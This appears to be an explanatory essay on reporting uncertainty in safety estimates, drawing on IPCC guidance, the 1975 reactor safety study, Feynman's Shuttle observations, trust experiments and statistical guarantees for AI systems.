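> The engineers plan to try up to 20 batches to find a better heater setting. They estimate a 1.6% chance that the liquid will pass 75 °C in at least one of them. If all their assumptions hold, the chance is at most 1%, and it comes only from misleading sensor readings. The weakest assumption is a limit on how sharply the peak temperature can vary with the heater setting. The engineers used the same method to set this limit for 18 similar tanks. No readings have contradicted it, but readings can't prove it, and the engineers estimate a 5% chance that it is too low. In tests on artificial functions, a limit four times too low made up to 13% of searches unsafe. The estimate takes the software and the sensor's accuracy as given. The search should stop if anyone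 changes the heater, thermometer, ingredients or model, or if readings contradict the limit.

This takes about a minute to read. A small table can then show how the estimate changes with the two least certain numbers, while the chance of failure when all assumptions hold stays fixed at 1%.

| Chance that the limit is too low | Overall risk if 13% of searches are then unsafe | Overall risk if all searches are then unsafe |
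|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 21% |

The original sentence, "safe with probability 99%", is the same for every cell in the table, although the overall risk varies almost twentyfold.

### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, keeps the probability of an outcome separate from the strength of the evidence. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out a scale for each in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The likelihood scale gives words for probabilities, such as "likely" for 66–100% and "exceptionally unlikely" for 0–1%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell report authors not to treat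 this verbal judgement as a probability.

IPCC authors should give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they don't then have to state the confidence. If they know only a quantity's order of magnitude, they should give a confidence level where possible, but no likelihood. When one finding depends on another, they should grade the two separately. Separate grades suit a safety certificate well. The claim that an unsafe search is exceptionally unlikely if the norm bound holds follows from a theorem and deserves very high confidence, but the claim that the bound does hold has limited evidence and would get a much lower grade.

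The guidance also helps with choosing the 5%. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty from incomplete understanding, and that groups converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each expert write down an estimate before the discussion. If three engineers wrote down 1%, 5% and 20% for the norm bound, the three rows of the table would show their disagreement. They also recommend giving the chances of both good and bad outcomes, because "99% safe" sounds better than "one search in 100 overheats a batch".

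The likelihood words are too coarse for most safety decisions. A risk of 1% and a risk of one in a million are both "exceptionally unlikely", but a plant's operators might accept only the second. The guidance recommends using numbers instead where there is enough information to support them.

### The reactor study and its summary

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year by tracing thousands of possible chains of equipment failures and human errors and calculating their probabilities. A 12-page summary compared the results with familiar dangers, stating, for example, that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people.

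The event, the period and the type of reactor were all clear, but the uncertainty was less clear. The passage on the likelihood of a core melt gave only a single figure, one in 20,000. Notes under the graphs gave the uncertainty as a factor of five in either direction, which would put the risk between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They considered the general method sound but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and they believed its error bounds were "greatly understated". The study had too little data and did not deal adequately with single causes that disable several safety systems at once, but it also made cautious assumptions and gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident. The reviewers added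 that no list of accident chains can ever be complete, which is the same problem as the plant's impure ingredient, on a much larger scale.

They were particularly critical of the summary, which was by far the most widely read part among the public and policy makers. It did not emphasise the uncertainties enough, and people had misused it in debates about reactor risk.

The NRC accepted these findings. In a policy statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew its endorsement of the summary and no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. It told its staff to send out the summary only with the review and the statement attached. Staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. This makes sense because an error that affects two designs equally cancels out in a comparison, although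 the error from leaving out an accident that can happen in only one of them does not.

The NRC also told its staff to point out that it is hard to have confidence in estimates far below what experience can show. When the study came out, commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the 3/n rule, that record supports an upper limit on the core melt rate of 1.5% per reactor per year, 300 times the study's estimate.

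Some analysts disagreed with the review and thought reactors were safer than the study claimed, but even they accepted that the study's error range might be too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981), named after the study's report number, cites an electricity-industry analysis that considered the error bounds perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly".

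### Estimates of Shuttle failure

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written after the 1986 Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

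Estimates for the main engines varied just as much. An independent engineer put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000 and management at 1 in 100,000. Averaging these figures would mean little, because they were based on very different evidence. Solid-fuel rockets had a long record, with 121 failures in almost 2,900 flights. Feynman thought that mature designs might fail once in 50 flights, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials argued that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

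One of the arguments for safety relied on a model fitted to data. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Engineers fitted a curve relating erosion to heat, although some data points were twice as high as the curve. Officials also claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion on one flight had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. Feynman objected that any erosion meant the joint was not working as designed, and that nobody understood the erosion well enough to predict how deep it would be next time.

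He also described how the conditions for certifying the engines weakened over time. Under the original rule, an engine could run for half as long as two sample engines had run without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, the limit became 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest crack. Later, NASA argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure. A manager who has the end conditions in writing before the first run can at least see when somebody changes them.

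### How readers respond to ranges and words

Engineers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make a manager distrust the whole analysis. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a field experiment on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the average ratings, where higher means more trust.

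| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no significant effect on trust, while the vague sentence clearly reduced it. Across all four experiments, however, the range slightly reduced trust in the number, but the vague sentence reduced it more than three times as much. Among 1,531 readers who took part on the BBC website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the rate seem less certain but did not reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

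Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.26 points. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, found no significant loss of trust from ranges, even for forecasts of deaths.

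Readers may notice a range without taking in how wide it is. In another experiment, van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. They suggest that people need context to judge whether a range is wide. A manager who sees "1% to 21%" may therefore also need to know what level of risk would change the decision.

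Reactions also differ between people. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which ranges made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of participants, but dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%.

Leaving out the quality of the evidence also affects how people read a number. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about eye protection against COVID-19. People who saw the evidence labeled "low" quality trusted the information less than those who saw no label, while a "high" label made no significant difference. Without a label, people responded as if the evidence was good. The IPCC's practice of omitting the confidence level when it is high fits this finding, but a certificate that rests on a doubtful norm bound needs a quality label.

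Words are a poor substitute for numbers because people interpret them differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% to the IPCC, 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% to NATO. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described triggering an avalanche, and one took it to mean 8%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of how patients and others interpret such terms, found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. If the engineer called the tank's 1.6% risk "rare", many readers would picture a much larger one. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also reports that people tend to overestimate low probabilities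 given in words and underestimate high ones.

Putting a numerical range next to a probability phrase helps readers interpret the phrase as intended. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 people what phrases such as "very unlikely" meant in sentences from US intelligence reports. When the official range followed the phrase in brackets, people's own ranges overlapped with it by 66% on average, compared with 32% when they saw only the words. A link to a table of definitions and a pop-up box helped much less.

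A common objection to careful reporting is that nobody reads long caveats. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier study that supports this objection, in which participants opened a linked table of definitions only one time in eight. Readers may also have missed the reactor study's factor of five, which was in the notes under its graphs. The engineer should therefore put the overall estimate and the weakest assumption at the top and move the derivations to an appendix.

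Most of these experiments tested ordinary readers of news and health information. A manager who is legally responsible for a chemical plant may read more carefully. The studies also measured trust and understanding, not the quality of decisions. Some loss of trust is reasonable when a number turns out to be uncertain.

### One number, a range or a grade

Specialists disagree about whether a report should give one overall probability, a range of probabilities, or a bound with a separate grade for the evidence. Each format leads to a different way of deciding.

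Suppose a better heater setting would save the plant $30,000, and an unsafe search would cost $1 million. The manager could first spend $18,000 to install the mechanical switch from the last section, which would prevent 95% of unsafe searches. The manager could also cancel the search and keep the present setting. The next table shows the expected gain from each option at the lowest, central and highest risks in the sensitivity table.

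| Option | Risk of 1.1% | Risk of 1.6% | Risk of 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without the switch | $19,000 | $14,000 | −$180,000 |
| Search with the switch | $11,450 | $11,200 | $1,500 |
| Keep the present setting | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With a single probability of 1.6%, the manager can minimise expected loss, which here means choosing the search without the switch. With a range, a cautious manager can choose the option with the best worst case, which is the search with the switch. The two rules give different answers because the best option changes at a risk of 1.9%, which is inside the range. Under either rule, the manager would reject the switch if the whole range were below 1.9% and choose it if the whole range were between 1.9% and 24%.

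The main argument for a single probability is that the decision implies one anyway. A manager who wants to maximise expected gain and searches without the switch is acting as if the risk were below 1.9%. A single number also makes it easy to account for the stakes. Ord and colleagues point out that an extra one-in-a-million chance matters if a billion people could die, but not if one house could burn down. But the number doesn't show whether the 1.6% comes from thousands of similar searches or from one engineer's guess. If it is a guess, it may be worth gathering more evidence before deciding.

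A range shows this uncertainty, but its ends are also judgements. If a colleague thought there was a 50% chance that the norm bound was too low, and that every search would be unsafe if it were, the worst case would rise to about 50%. Decision-makers following the worst-case rule would then keep the present setting, however little support the colleague's view had. The guardrail in the exploding-bandit experiment was too cautious for the same reason.

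A bound with a grade separates what the engineer has proved from what the engineer believes. But no calculation can combine "at most 1%" with "limited evidence", so the manager needs a separate rule, such as relying on a bound only if there is strong evidence for every assumption. The NRC set a rule of this kind when it said to use the reactor study for comparisons but not as the main basis for decisions. Such a rule is simple and hard to manipulate, but it ignores costs and would treat a 5% doubt and a 20% doubt the same way if both were graded "limited evidence".

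The most useful report for the tank would give the central estimate, the range and the risk at which the decision changes. The engineer can also express this risk as the chance that the norm bound is too low. If 13% of searches are unsafe when the bound is too low, the search without the switch is better only if that chance is below about 7%. If every search would be unsafe in that case, the chance has to be below 0.9%. The switch lowers the expected gain by only $2,800 at the central estimate, so a manager who isn't sure about these figures has good reason to buy it.

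### Guarantees for AI systems

Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, advise policy makers on uncertainty estimates from machine learning. They warn that the assumption behind conformal prediction often fails in practice, and that this is often impossible to detect. For example, a classifier for eye scans may fail at a hospital with different equipment. They recommend relying on carefully designed tests and building systems on the assumption that a confident model may be wrong. This is good advice, but an official who has to approve a particular system also needs numbers for that system.

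Wicker and colleagues computed a certificate for a network that advises pilots. The certificate clearly defines the event, which is wrong advice somewhere in a chosen region of inputs, but its probability is over network weights, not flights. To estimate failures per year, an aviation official would also need to know how often aircraft enter that region and how often networks with such a certificate turn out to be wrong.

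Lindemann and colleagues tested a car among simulated pedestrians, and their guarantee for it is closer to what an official needs. It applies to a single run, a failure means coming too close to a pedestrian, and the main assumptions are explicit.

A transport official could receive the test result as a short statement: "In a driving simulator, the car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs, so the true rate in that simulator could be as high as 4.7%. The result does not cover real streets, other intersections or pedestrians who react to the car."
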